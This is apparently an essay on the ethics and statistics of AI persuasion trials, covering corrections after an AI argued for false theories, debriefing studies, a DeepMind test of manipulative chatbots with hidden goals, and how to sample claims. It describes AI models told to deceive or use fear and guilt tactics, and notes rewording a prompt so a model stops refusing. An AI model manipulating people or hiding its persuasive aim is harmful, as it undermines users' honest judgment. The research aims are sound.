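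In the bunking trials, Costello and colleagues corrected participants in two stages. Participants who had heard the case for a theory first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's hidden instructions, and whose task was to find and rebut each false statement. Afterwards, they rated the theory a third time.

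An AI correction suits these trials because participants named their own theories, and researchers can't write a correction in advance for a theory they haven't heard yet. On average, it more than reversed the effect of the first conversation:

| Study | Rise after the AI argued for the theory | Fall after the correction | Final rating minus first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 19.2 | −5.8 |
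| 2 | 11.9 | 15.4 | −3.2 |

The rises are adjusted for people's starting ratings, so the rows don't add up exactly.

These averages could hide some people who stayed misled. If 90% of participants ended 10 points below their first rating and 10% ended 32 points above it, the average would still be 5.8 points below the first average. Researchers should also report how many participants end with a higher rating than they started with.

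In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their first rating, about 6 points lower than people whom the AI misled and then corrected. Some of the false case's effect may have lasted after the correction. But the two groups had different conversations, and rebutting particular false statements may lower belief less than arguing against the whole theory.

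The third rating also covered only the theory under discussion. Arguing for one theory had raised belief in others and increased trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A correction that rebuts statements about chemtrails may leave both changes in place. It may also do little about misleading arguments built from true statements, which contain few false statements to rebut. For those arguments, the correcting AI also needs instructions to supply the missing context.

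In the first three studies, only people who had heard the case for a theory got a correction. But in the first two, the AI could also invent evidence against a theory, and in the first, 11.8% of its checkable statements against theories were false. An automated check rated about 2% of the theories true. If that is right, the AI argued against a true theory with roughly 27 people across the three studies, and none of them got a correction. The fourth study corrected both groups, and the effect of debunking remained after the correction, so correcting everyone seems to be the better practice.

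### Why false beliefs can survive a correction

Psychologists have studied for decades why people keep using information after learning that it is false. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) distinguish two related effects. The continued influence effect occurs when people use retracted information in later reasoning. Belief perseverance occurs when they hold on to an opinion after the information that produced it has been retracted.

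Suppose an AI tells a resident of the invented town that the dam's builder bribed the inspectors. She explains this to herself by supposing that the builder was short of money, which would also be why the concrete looks cheap. The researchers then tell her that there was no bribe. She keeps her explanation because it doesn't mention the bribe, and she still distrusts the dam.

A retraction alone doesn't address that explanation, while a refutation also says why the original information was wrong. Siebert and Siebert review research finding that refutations work better than retractions, and that detailed refutations seem to work better than single-sentence ones. In their own experiment with 251 people, giving participants an opposing case supplied by someone else (counter-speech) worked better than having them write an alternative explanation themselves. Counter-speech takes more work to prepare,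 but an AI can do much of it.

In earlier experiments, people also held on to a false belief more firmly after writing an explanation for it. This could be a problem in persuasion trials, where researchers often ask participants why they changed their minds. In the fourth bunking study, participants wrote a new post about the theory before the correction. If the AI has argued for something false, it may be safer to correct participants before asking for explanations.

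### Standard debriefings often fail

Many misinformation studies end with a short, general debriefing about what the study involved. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such debriefings work by randomly assigning participants to answer the final questions before or after the debriefing.

Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who had also read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher (95% interval roughly 2.7 to 14.1). The debriefing may have removed about 40% of the effect, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Debriefing worked more consistently in a similar test with harmless myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

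Debriefing people sooner worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole. Clayton and colleagues then combined an early debriefing with a detailed fact-check and a box that participants had to tick to confirm they had seen false information. In two studies totaling 4,772 people, this improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

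The improvement may be partly superficial. People answered soon after ticking a box next to a sentence that stated the correct answer, so some may have repeated it without believing it. Costello's participants also had to confirm that they had probably seen false claims, so their final ratings may not reflect their beliefs either. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether people sincerely changed their beliefs and whether the change lasts.

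The correction also has to be accurate and clear about which claim it covers. According to one of the sentences next to the box, there was no evidence that anyone created COVID-19 in a Chinese laboratory. A participant could easily take this to mean that the virus can't have leaked from a laboratory either, which is a separate question and still in dispute. Researchers who choose a disputed claim risk replacing one overconfident belief with another, so for false targets they should choose claims that the evidence has clearly refuted.

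### Does the correction last?

Participants in Costello's study gave their third rating immediately after the correction, so it can't show what they believed a week later. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a false story but forget the warning that came with it. Belief in the story could then return after the researchers have stopped measuring it.

*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) tested a debriefing in Ireland during the pandemic. Each participant saw two of four invented news stories, one of which claimed that coffee protected people from severe COVID-19. The debriefing showed both stories again, said that the researchers had made them up, and gave correct information. A week later, 1,547 people rated all four stories.

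Average belief in the invented stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. Reading a story and then its correction left people believing it slightly less than people who were seeing it for the first time (18.9 versus 22.1). There was also no sign that the stories had a lasting effect on planned health behavior, such as getting vaccinated.

One story was harder to correct. It said the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. After a second correction at the end of the follow-up, about 22% of participants still said they believed it, compared with 5–7% for each of the other stories. About half of that 22% also said they remembered the events.

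This result is encouraging but may not apply to AI trials. Most people had doubted the invented stories from the start, so there was little belief to remove. They had also read only a few sentences each, whereas participants in a bunking trial spend several minutes with an AI that responds to their own reasons for doubt. Only 37% of the original participants were included in the follow-up analysis, and they may have trusted the researchers more than those who didn't return.

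*Debriefing works* also describes an earlier study that followed people for six months, with similarly good results. But memories fade over six months even without debriefing, so that result is weaker evidence about the first few weeks, when a person might act on a false belief. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, report another successful debriefing after a study of detailed false memories.

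### The conflict with follow-up tests

Researchers who want to measure how long a false belief lasts have to leave it uncorrected. Correcting it after ten minutes protects participants but ends the measurement. If researchers wait a month, participants can repeat the belief or act on it in the meantime.

Delaying the correction also means that some people never get it. In the Irish study, 4,228 people took part, 2,282 left a valid email address, and 1,738 completed the follow-up. If Greene and Murphy had saved the correction for the follow-up survey, 59% of participants would have missed it. They could have emailed the correction to some of these people, but not to the 1,946 who left no valid address.

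Following up corrected participants avoids this problem and shows whether the correction lasts, but it can't show whether the false belief would have lasted without the correction. Greene and Murphy corrected every participant because they didn't want anyone to leave with false beliefs about the pandemic. As a result, they can't tell how much of the fall in belief came from the debriefing.

One solution is to use different claims to measure how long false beliefs last and whether corrections hold. Researchers could delay the correction for a harmless false claim, such as the wrong country for Mount Kilimanjaro, but correct harmful claims at once and check a week later that the correction held. This assumes that harmful beliefs fade at a similar rate to harmless ones, which may be wrong. People might forget a quiz answer within days but keep thinking about a theory that frightens them.

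### Misleading fewer people

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that debriefing can't fully make up for deceiving people, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. This is a reason to mislead as few people as possible, however good the correction is.

The voter trials by Lin and colleagues and the British policy trials by Hackenburg and colleagues randomized which side the AI argued. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that this kept the experiments from shifting opinion overall. But the shifts cancel only if they are equally large. In the US presidential trial, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. With equal numbers of each, these voters would have moved an average of 1.2 points toward Harris, though in a trial of this size that is very unlikely to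 affect an election.

Randomizing the direction of persuasion does much less to limit harm when the claims are factual. If half the participants move 12 points toward a truth and the other half move 12 points toward a falsehood, the average stays the same but half of them are worse informed. Researchers can mislead fewer people by assigning fewer to the false side. Suppose a trial has 900 people and individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points. An equal split misleads 450 people and gives a standard error of 1.47 points for the difference between the two sides. Assigning only 300 people to the false side misleads a third fewer people and raises the standard error by about 6%, to 1.56 points.

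Simulated participants can replace real ones in some tests. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind used them to push its model harder than the company considered acceptable with real people. The study measured how often the model used manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When the instructions called for such tactics, they appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies to real people and 64.5% of its replies to simulated people. Simulations can therefore help show what a model will do, but these would have overstated how often it did so with real participants. They also can't show whether a real person would have believed the model.

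Researchers can also limit how participants act on a false belief, as the bunking trials did by using mock posts. Participants knew the posts were imaginary, so this step involved no deception, but people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The DeepMind study instead offered petitions and donations that seemed real but had no effect outside the study. This probably measures real behavior more closely, but it requires another deception that researchers then have to explain to participants.

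### Claims about things that don't exist

Researchers can limit harm by testing false claims about invented products, which no one can buy. Trivia is nearly as safe, and because its answers are true or false, researchers can also use it to measure whether true claims persuade more than false ones. With an invented product, the AI has no facts to contradict unless researchers supply them, for example by giving participants a fact sheet and then having the AI argue against it.

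Invented claims can still do harm, because people can draw general lessons from them. If an AI convinces someone that an invented plant remedy is safer than a new synthetic one, that person may apply the same reasoning when choosing real medicines. The correction should therefore address the general argument as well as say that the product is fictional.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of manipulation and harm caused by the process. An AI that makes someone feel guilty to stop her thinking clearly has treated her badly, even if the choice she is making is trivial. Using invented claims reduces harm from the outcome but not from the process.

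### Google DeepMind's three domains

The DeepMind study is the largest test so far of low-stakes substitutes. It consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been superseded. The company's ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research.

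In the policy experiments, participants discussed one of three real policies for their country, such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two invented funds, one steady and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One supplement in each pair was stronger but had more side effects, or side effects that were less well known, so neither choice was clearly correct.

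The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. Some talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to an AI that had the same goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The comparison group turned over information cards that also favored one side. The study therefore measures the AI's effect relative to one-sided text, and that effect would probably be larger if the comparison group had instead had an unrelated conversation.

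Afterwards, participants in each experiment could take two actions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a civic group. The groups were invented, and the researchers told participants not to leave the browser window, to stop them from looking the groups up. In finance, participants could ask to see an adviser and stake a further bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The study ended with a debriefing video, written information and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood the debriefing.

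The table gives the share of people who took each action. The "changed sides" rows cover only people who initially leaned away from the side the AI or the cards favored.

| Domain and outcome | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
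| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance and its smallest in health. It changed people's actions much less than their preferences. Neither AI condition significantly raised donations, requests for a financial adviser, or either health action.

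The study also counted people who were neutral or already leaned toward the favored side, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. In finance, 49% did so with the manipulative AI and 17% with the cards. In health, fewer did so with the AI that had only a hidden goal (50%) than with the cards (58%).

In the policy experiments, telling the AI to manipulate people made it use manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but had no significant effect on any outcome. Researchers who measure only how far people move on a policy may therefore be able to limit harm by leaving out such instructions, without losing much. In health, though, the instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, so they may matter more on some subjects than on others.

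### Do results on safe claims carry over?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain don't reliably predict results in another, and that companies should test a model in the high-risk areas where people will use it. The manipulative AI got people to change sides more often than the cards did, by about 30 percentage points in finance but 9 in health.

Part of that difference comes from the cards. The health cards changed the most minds, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. If we ignore the cards, the manipulative AI got 55% of people to change sides in health and 49% in policy, so health no longer looks like the hardest area to persuade people in. The AI may also have argued differently on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that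 its safeguards may have made it stick more closely to the information in its instructions. The domains therefore differed in the claims, the comparison and the AI's behavior, and the study can't separate their effects.

The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. But these comparisons combined the AI conversations with the cards, so they show that people in some countries were more likely to change sides or sign a petition, not that the AI had a larger effect there. Indian participants also discussed different policies and funds. The facial recognition claim had the same wording in Britain and the United States, so comparing the AI's effect on that claim alone would be a fairer test of whether the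 country matters.

None of the nine experiments included a dangerous claim, so they can't show directly whether results for safe claims predict results for harmful ones. But results can vary widely even among fairly safe claims, so it is risky to extrapolate from a single one. The debriefing experiments show this risk more directly, since a standard debriefing worked fairly well on myths about toilets but left much of the effect of vaccine misinformation in place. A team that tested its correction only on trivia could easily assume it would also work on a medical claim. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, a paper on studies that make participants feel excluded, advises researchers to use only debriefings that have already proved effective and to check afterwards that they worked. For persuasion trials, debriefings should already have proved effective on similar kinds of claims.

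It isn't clear whether tests on safe claims overstate or understate how persuasive AI would be on dangerous ones. One suggestion is that fear makes people easier to persuade when their health is at stake. In the DeepMind policy experiments, the AI tended to be less persuasive when it appealed to fear. But it may have used these appeals more with people who were already resisting, and fear in a debate about railways is not much like fear of a stroke.

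Researchers could test a series of claims that gradually become more like the dangerous one. They might start with a claim about an invented supplement, then have the AI argue that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. That claim is false and concerns people's own bodies, but someone who believes it will only stop cracking their knuckles. If the AI shifts people's beliefs by similar amounts on both claims, that is some evidence that people aren't more careful just because a health claim is about something real.

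Researchers can also study a dangerous subject by having the AI argue for the true claim, such as that people with high blood pressure should keep taking their tablets even when they feel well. Many people already agree, so researchers would need to recruit people who are unsure. Suppose the AI moves them 8 points toward this claim, and moves other people 8 points toward true trivia answers and 6 points toward false ones. It would be reasonable to guess that the AI would also move people about 6 points toward the false claim about tablets. This assumes that true claims have the same advantage over false ones on both subjects, which only a trial of the dangerous claim could test.

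## How many claims to use and how to draw them

If a thousand people discuss one claim with an AI, researchers learn a lot about that claim but little about claims in general, because they have sampled only one. Recruiting another thousand people to discuss the same claim doesn't help much.

Herbert Clark described this problem in psychology in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). He criticized studies that tested people on a short list of words and then drew conclusions about the language as a whole. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words, so the results might not have held for a different list.

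Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, extended the criticism to comparisons between categories. If an experiment on how people treat men and women uses one man and one woman, any difference in treatment could come from something about those two people other than their gender. Similarly, if a persuasion trial compares a true claim about volcanoes with a false one about taxes, the result may depend more on the topics than on whether the claims are true.

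Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* that ignoring differences between stimuli can produce false positives far more often than the intended 5%. They recommended statistical models that treat both participants and stimuli as samples. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2023) applied this idea to political surveys in *Generalizing Survey Experiments Using Topic Sampling*. They proposed defining a population of topics and drawing many of them at random, and used the method to study party cues.

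### What more claims buy

Suppose researchers draw K claims at random and spread N participants evenly over them. Half of the participants talk to a persuading AI and half are in a comparison group. The variance of the average effect is approximately:

variance = σc²/K + 4σe²/N

σc is the standard deviation of the true effects across claims. σe is the standard deviation among people in the same group who rate the same claim, after adjusting for their first ratings. The first term reflects chance variation in which claims are drawn, and the second reflects chance variation in which people are. The 4 appears because each group has N/2 people, so each group's average has a variance of 2σe²/N, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances.

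The standard error is the square root of the total. The table shows it in points, assuming σc is 4 and σe is 20.

| Claims | 1,000 participants | 4,000 participants | 40,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 700 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With two claims, increasing the sample from 4,000 to 40,000 people reduces the standard error from 2.9 to 2.8 points. Keeping 4,000 people but using 40 claims reduces it to 0.9. If the average effect is 9 points, using 40 claims instead of two narrows the 95% interval from about 3.3–14.7 to about 7.2–10.8.

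Even these figures make the two-claim trial look more precise than it is, because they assume that researchers already know σc. If researchers have to estimate it from two claims, the multiplier on the standard error rises from about 2 to 12.7, and the interval is usually too wide to be useful. The multiplier is 2.3 with ten claims and about 2 with 40.

With 40 claims and 4,000 participants, the two terms of the formula are equal. Adding more claims lowers the standard error further, but not below 0.6 points. Spreading participants over many claims also makes the estimate for each claim imprecise. With 50 people in each group per claim, the estimated effect on a single claim has a standard error of 4 points.

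If researchers care only about the claims they tested, the first term disappears. A government that wants to know how a chatbot might affect one particular referendum should assign all its participants to that question.

### Ranking AI systems

When two systems argue about the same claims, the differences between claims partly cancel out, because a claim that is easy for one system is usually easy for the other. What remains is claim-by-model variation, meaning that the gap between the systems differs from claim to claim. If σd is the standard deviation of that gap, and half of the N participants talk to each system:

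variance of the average gap = σd²/K + 4σe²/N

With a σd of 2 points and 4,000 participants, the standard error is 1.5 points for two claims and 0.7 for 40. If each system argued about a separate set of claims, the first term would be 2σc²/K, and the standard errors would rise to 4.0 and 1.1. Researchers should therefore give every system the same claims.

A σd of 2 also means that a system with an average lead of 2 points would truly be less persuasive on about one claim in six. A ranking based on one claim can therefore easily be wrong, however many people take part. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 ranked in opposite order on the two claims that Chen and colleagues tested, although chance could also explain that.

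### How the British trials got to 707 stances

Hackenburg and colleagues built by far the largest set of claims in the trials described here. They first chose ten stances from YouGov polls, aiming for varied subjects, moderate public support and political balance. Four leaned toward Labour, four toward the Conservatives and two were neutral. Half of the ten included a drawback of the policy. For example, one was that Britain should end tax breaks for private schools even if some would have to close. Including a drawback probably helps to keep support moderate, but it also gives the AI something to explain away.

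The researchers wanted a much wider range of stances for the later conversations. They collected all 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that had no bearing on current British politics, made sense only in Britain, or named individual people, which left 384. They also listed 15 issue areas, such as healthcare, immigration and transport. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each, for another 360. The researchers then read all 744 and removed those that were unclear, irrelevant, inappropriate or awkwardly worded. They used the remaining 697 stances in Studies 2 and 3, and the original ten bring the total to 707.

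This collection is broad, but it isn't a random sample from a defined population. It includes only topics that YouGov thought worth polling, so very obscure topics are probably rare. Removing topics about individuals also excluded political candidates, and a choice between two candidates produced the smallest effect in the trials on partisan claims. The stances are political opinions, so the set can't be used to measure a truth advantage.

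The set of stances is also less balanced than the method suggests. About 49% of the 697 stances lean toward Labour, 31% toward the Conservatives, and 20% are neutral. GPT-4o was told to write equal numbers of liberal and conservative stances, so the imbalance probably comes mostly from the YouGov topics. The AI always argued for the stance it was given, so a model that argues better for left-leaning stances would look somewhat more persuasive on this set than on an even one.

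The number of stances also overstates their variety, because four stances on the same sub-topic are likely to have similar effects. If those effects had a correlation of 0.5, the 360 stances from GPT-4o would carry as much information as 144 unrelated ones, which is still plenty. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a study's generality depends on its issues and AI models as well as its participants. Their study provides a much stronger basis for generalizing across issues than a trial with one or two.

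### How much effects varied between stances

Hackenburg and colleagues organized their results by model, training method and instructions rather than by issue, but a later experiment gives some idea of how much the effects varied between stances. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ranked 688 of the stances by how far they had moved people. The stances it picked had effects ranging from 10.1 to 21.3 points. The weakest of these was at the 66th percentile, so about a third of the 688 stances had effects of at least 10.1 points.

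If the effects roughly follow a normal curve, those two figures imply an average of about 8.4 points and a standard deviation of about 4.1. Some of that spread is noise, because the British trials had only about 100 persuasive conversations per stance. Even if every stance were equally easy to argue for, the estimates would have had a standard deviation of about 2. Removing that noise leaves a standard deviation of about 3.6.

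This calculation is rough because it depends heavily on a single extreme value and the ranking included small adjustments. But it agrees with the earlier trial of written messages on ten American issues, where the average effect was 5.77 points and the standard deviation across issues was 2.32. Applying that ratio to the 9.4-point average in the British conversations gives a standard deviation of 3.8. So the assumed value of 4 seems reasonable for policy claims, though it could well be too low for a set that mixes policies, trivia and conspiracy theories.

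### Ten stances that the debaters chose

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used only ten British policy stances for its contests over attitudes. The 56 elite debaters chose the ten they expected to argue most persuasively, by deliberative vote. The laypeople and professional canvassers then had to argue for the same ten.

The debaters chose the stances themselves, which made the test harder for the AI. Even so, the AI's effect of 13.9 points in the first two studies may be higher than it would be for policy stances in general. Choosing the stances may also account for part of the debaters' lead of about a point over the best laypeople (8.3 to 7.2).

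The AI's lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant on all ten stances, but it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Ten random draws from a normal curve typically span about three standard deviations, so the lead's standard deviation across stances (σd) is roughly 2 points, and some of that variation is due to chance. The gap between two chatbots may vary less, because they argue more alike than a chatbot and a person do.

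The statistical analysis treats the participants and persuaders as samples from larger groups, but not the ten stances, so the published intervals describe these stances only. For example, the AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Treating the stances as a random draw with a σd of 2 would widen the interval to about 2.7 to 6.5. The AI would still be clearly ahead, so ten stances were enough for the main conclusion, though they wouldn't have been enough to establish a lead of 1 or 2 points.

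The trial also collected more data on each claim without recruiting more people, by letting participants return for further conversations on different stances. Across the three studies of attitudes, 4,055 people provided 16,088 conversations. An earlier conversation might change how someone responds to a later one, so the researchers adjusted for how many conversations each person had already had.

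### Sixty stances chosen because they had worked before

The disclosure experiment drew its stances very differently. It tested whether a chatbot persuades people less when they know what it is doing. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policy stances. A third saw no label, and a third saw a label saying they were talking to an AI. The rest also read that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and hide this aim, and they saw the text of its instructions.

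| What participants saw | Average shift toward the AI's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no detectable difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Revealing the aim and the instructions cut the shift roughly in half.

The researchers picked four stances from each of the 15 issue areas. They took the one Labour-leaning stance and the one Conservative-leaning stance that had moved people most in the earlier trials, then added the next two most effective stances, whichever way they leaned. They slightly marked down stances that had lopsided initial ratings or nearly repeated the wording of another stance. Because they took four stances from every area, 21 of the 60 ranked outside the overall top 60, including one that ranked 235th.

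Choosing persuasive stances was sensible for this question. If the chatbot had moved people by only 2 points, halving its effect would have removed 1 point. A trial would need about 45 times as many people to detect a 1-point reduction as to detect the reduction of almost 7 points that the researchers found. They also state that their results apply to issues on which AI does persuade people.

It is less clear how far the result extends to issues where persuasion has smaller effects. Disclosure reduced the shift by 7.6 points for the more persuadable half of the stances and by 6.2 points for the less persuadable half. But even the less persuadable half had earlier effects of 10 points or more, so the comparison leaves out about two thirds of the original stances.

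They also report that the estimated reduction appeared on all 60 stances. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because each stance had only about eight people per condition and the method pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average. All 60 estimates would probably look alike even if disclosure worked much better on some stances than on others.

### When choosing by past effect goes wrong

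This experiment's figure of 12.6 points would be a poor estimate of how persuasive AI is on a typical policy, because the researchers left out most of the stances on which AI had done badly. Selecting claims by past effect also spoils comparisons between kinds of claims. If researchers pick the 20 most persuasive polarized claims and the 20 most persuasive unpolarized ones, they learn about the extremes of each group but little about how typical claims in the two groups differ.

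There is a second, less obvious problem. A claim may have a high estimate because it is easy to argue for or because of a lucky sample, and the claims at the top of a ranking have usually had some luck. This is the same regression to the mean that affects participants selected for extreme ratings. If effects follow a normal curve:

expected true effect = average + [σc² ÷ (σc² + SE²)] × (estimate − average)

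SE is the standard error of the claim's own estimate. Suppose the average effect is 9 points, σc is 4 and one claim has an estimated effect of 21. If that estimate comes from 100 conversations (SE 2), the true effect is probably about 18.6. If it comes from 25 conversations (SE 4), the true effect is probably about 15. A new trial planned around an effect of 21 will recruit too few people.

The disclosure experiment's 12.6-point shift is toward the low end of the 10.1–21.3 range its claims were drawn from, as regression to the mean would predict. But the experiment also used a newer chatbot and shorter conversations, and the researchers presented the conversations as outreach from a campaign, so we can't say how much of the drop is due to regression.

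Testing the chosen claims on new participants solves this second problem, because the new estimate isn't inflated by the luck that got those claims chosen. The estimate still applies only to persuasive claims.

A developer worried about the worst case should test the claims a propagandist would pick, because a propagandist doesn't pick at random. If the average effect is 9 points and σc is 4, the most persuadable of 40 claims would have a true effect of about 18 points, twice the average. Developers should report such a figure as a worst case, alongside the average from a random draw.

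### Drawing a mixed set

Most of the trials so far have used only policy claims or only conspiracy theories. A mixed set would let researchers study truth, polarization and salience with the same models and procedure. The following example, in which all numbers are invented, has 60 claims and 6,000 participants.

Researchers first decide which claims they want to draw conclusions about, such as those that people in one country saw in the news or on social media in the past year. They then list such claims, taking false ones from fact-checkers' archives, true ones from official statistics and policies from pollsters' questions. Each source has a slant; fact-checkers, for example, prefer claims that are already spreading. The list might have 900 claims, 300 of each kind.

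Next, before drawing any claims, the team and the ethics board agree on a written rule for which claims to exclude. For example, the rule might remove every claim that could lead someone who believes it to hurt themselves or others. If it removes 60 of the 300 false claims, the results will cover 80% of the false claims on the list, and the team should report this. Removing claims one by one after the draw makes it much harder to say what the remaining ones represent.

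The team draws 80 claims of each kind at random for a pilot. It then sorts them into strata, which are groups that share the same properties. Truth has three values here: true, false and policy. Combined with high or low polarization and high or low salience, this makes 12 strata. The invented town with the dam could supply an example of each:

| | True | False | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized, salient | The dam cost more than its budget | The dam doubled everyone's water bill | The town should build a second dam |
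| Polarized, low-salience | The last Blue mayor closed a footpath | The last Green mayor sold a park bench | The town should name a lane after the Blues' founder |
| Unpolarized, salient | Last winter's flood closed the school | Last winter's flood destroyed the school | The town should raise its flood wall |
| Unpolarized, low-salience | The dam's turbines came from Austria | The dam's turbines came from Norway | Market day should move to Thursday |

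The turbine claims are a matched pair, since one is a true answer and the other a false answer to the same question. Pairs like this make the comparison of true and false claims more precise, so the team should look for them.

To measure polarization and salience, the team has 600 people in the pilot each rate 20 claims and say how much they have heard about each one, which gives every claim 50 ratings. The team might call a claim polarized if the two parties' supporters differ by 20 points or more. With 25 supporters of each party rating a claim, that gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so some claims will land in the wrong stratum. The team can use the first ratings in the main trial to check each claim's stratum.

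The pilot ratings also show which claims leave too little room for ratings to move. The team might replace a claim if more than 30% of pilot participants rate it 0 or 100. A lower cutoff would remove more of the firmly held beliefs that the team wants to study.

Before the trial, the team also measures the attempt rate by asking the model to argue each side of each claim. The disclosure researchers generated five opening replies per stance, and ten for any stance that caused trouble. Five replies are enough to catch a model that refuses half the time, but if it refuses 20% of the time, all five will contain no refusal about one time in three. With twenty replies, that would happen about one time in a hundred.

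In their pilot, the model refused in five of ten tests to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". The refusals stopped when they changed the ending to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax". The new wording is also milder, so people may find it easier to accept. A team that rewords a claim should therefore collect new initial ratings for it. If the model won't argue for a claim under any wording, dropping the claim limits the result to claims the model will argue for, while keeping it measures the model's effect as deployed, including refusals.

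A random number generator then orders the claims within each stratum. The first five go into the trial, and the next ones on the list serve as replacements. Each claim is assigned 100 people: 50 are in the comparison group, 25 hear the AI argue for the claim and 25 hear it argue against it. Randomizing the direction helps with headroom, and it also means that the truthful side sometimes affirms a claim and sometimes denies one, which was rarely possible in the trials on conspiracy theories.

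The comparison group is twice as large as each of the others because its drift counts twice in the truth advantage, once on each side. With σc at 4, σe at 20, and a truth advantage that varies between claims with a standard deviation of 4, the design gives these standard errors:

| Estimate | Claims | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in one stratum | 5 | 2.2 |
| Polarized claims minus unpolarized claims | 30 and 30 | 1.3 |
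| Truth advantage | 40 | 1.4 |

The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point truth advantage, but would probably miss a 2-point advantage. The individual strata are too small for firm conclusions, so the team should treat their results as a guide to what to study in the next trial.

All of these rules belong in a preregistration, a public plan that the team files before collecting data. It should include the list of claims, the order of the replacements, the cutoffs for dropping a claim, and the procedure if a claim's truth becomes uncertain during the trial, for example because an official statistic is revised. Without such rules, a team could drop a claim because its result was awkward and justify the decision on other grounds afterwards.

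The report should give the effect in every stratum and the number of claims behind it. An overall average should weight each stratum by its share of the claim population, because equal-sized strata rarely match those shares. If the AI moves people 12 points on low-salience claims and 6 on salient ones, the unweighted average is 9. If 80% of the claims on the original list have low salience, the average for that list is 10.8. Publishing the result for each claim also lets other teams choose claims or check a ranking, as the disclosure researchers did with the British stances.

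The team should also report the range of effects to expect on a claim it didn't test. With an average effect of 9 points and a σc of 4, the interval for the average might run from 7.5 to 10.5, but the true effect on a new claim could plausibly be from 1 to 17. A campaign manager or regulator worried about a particular claim needs the wider range.
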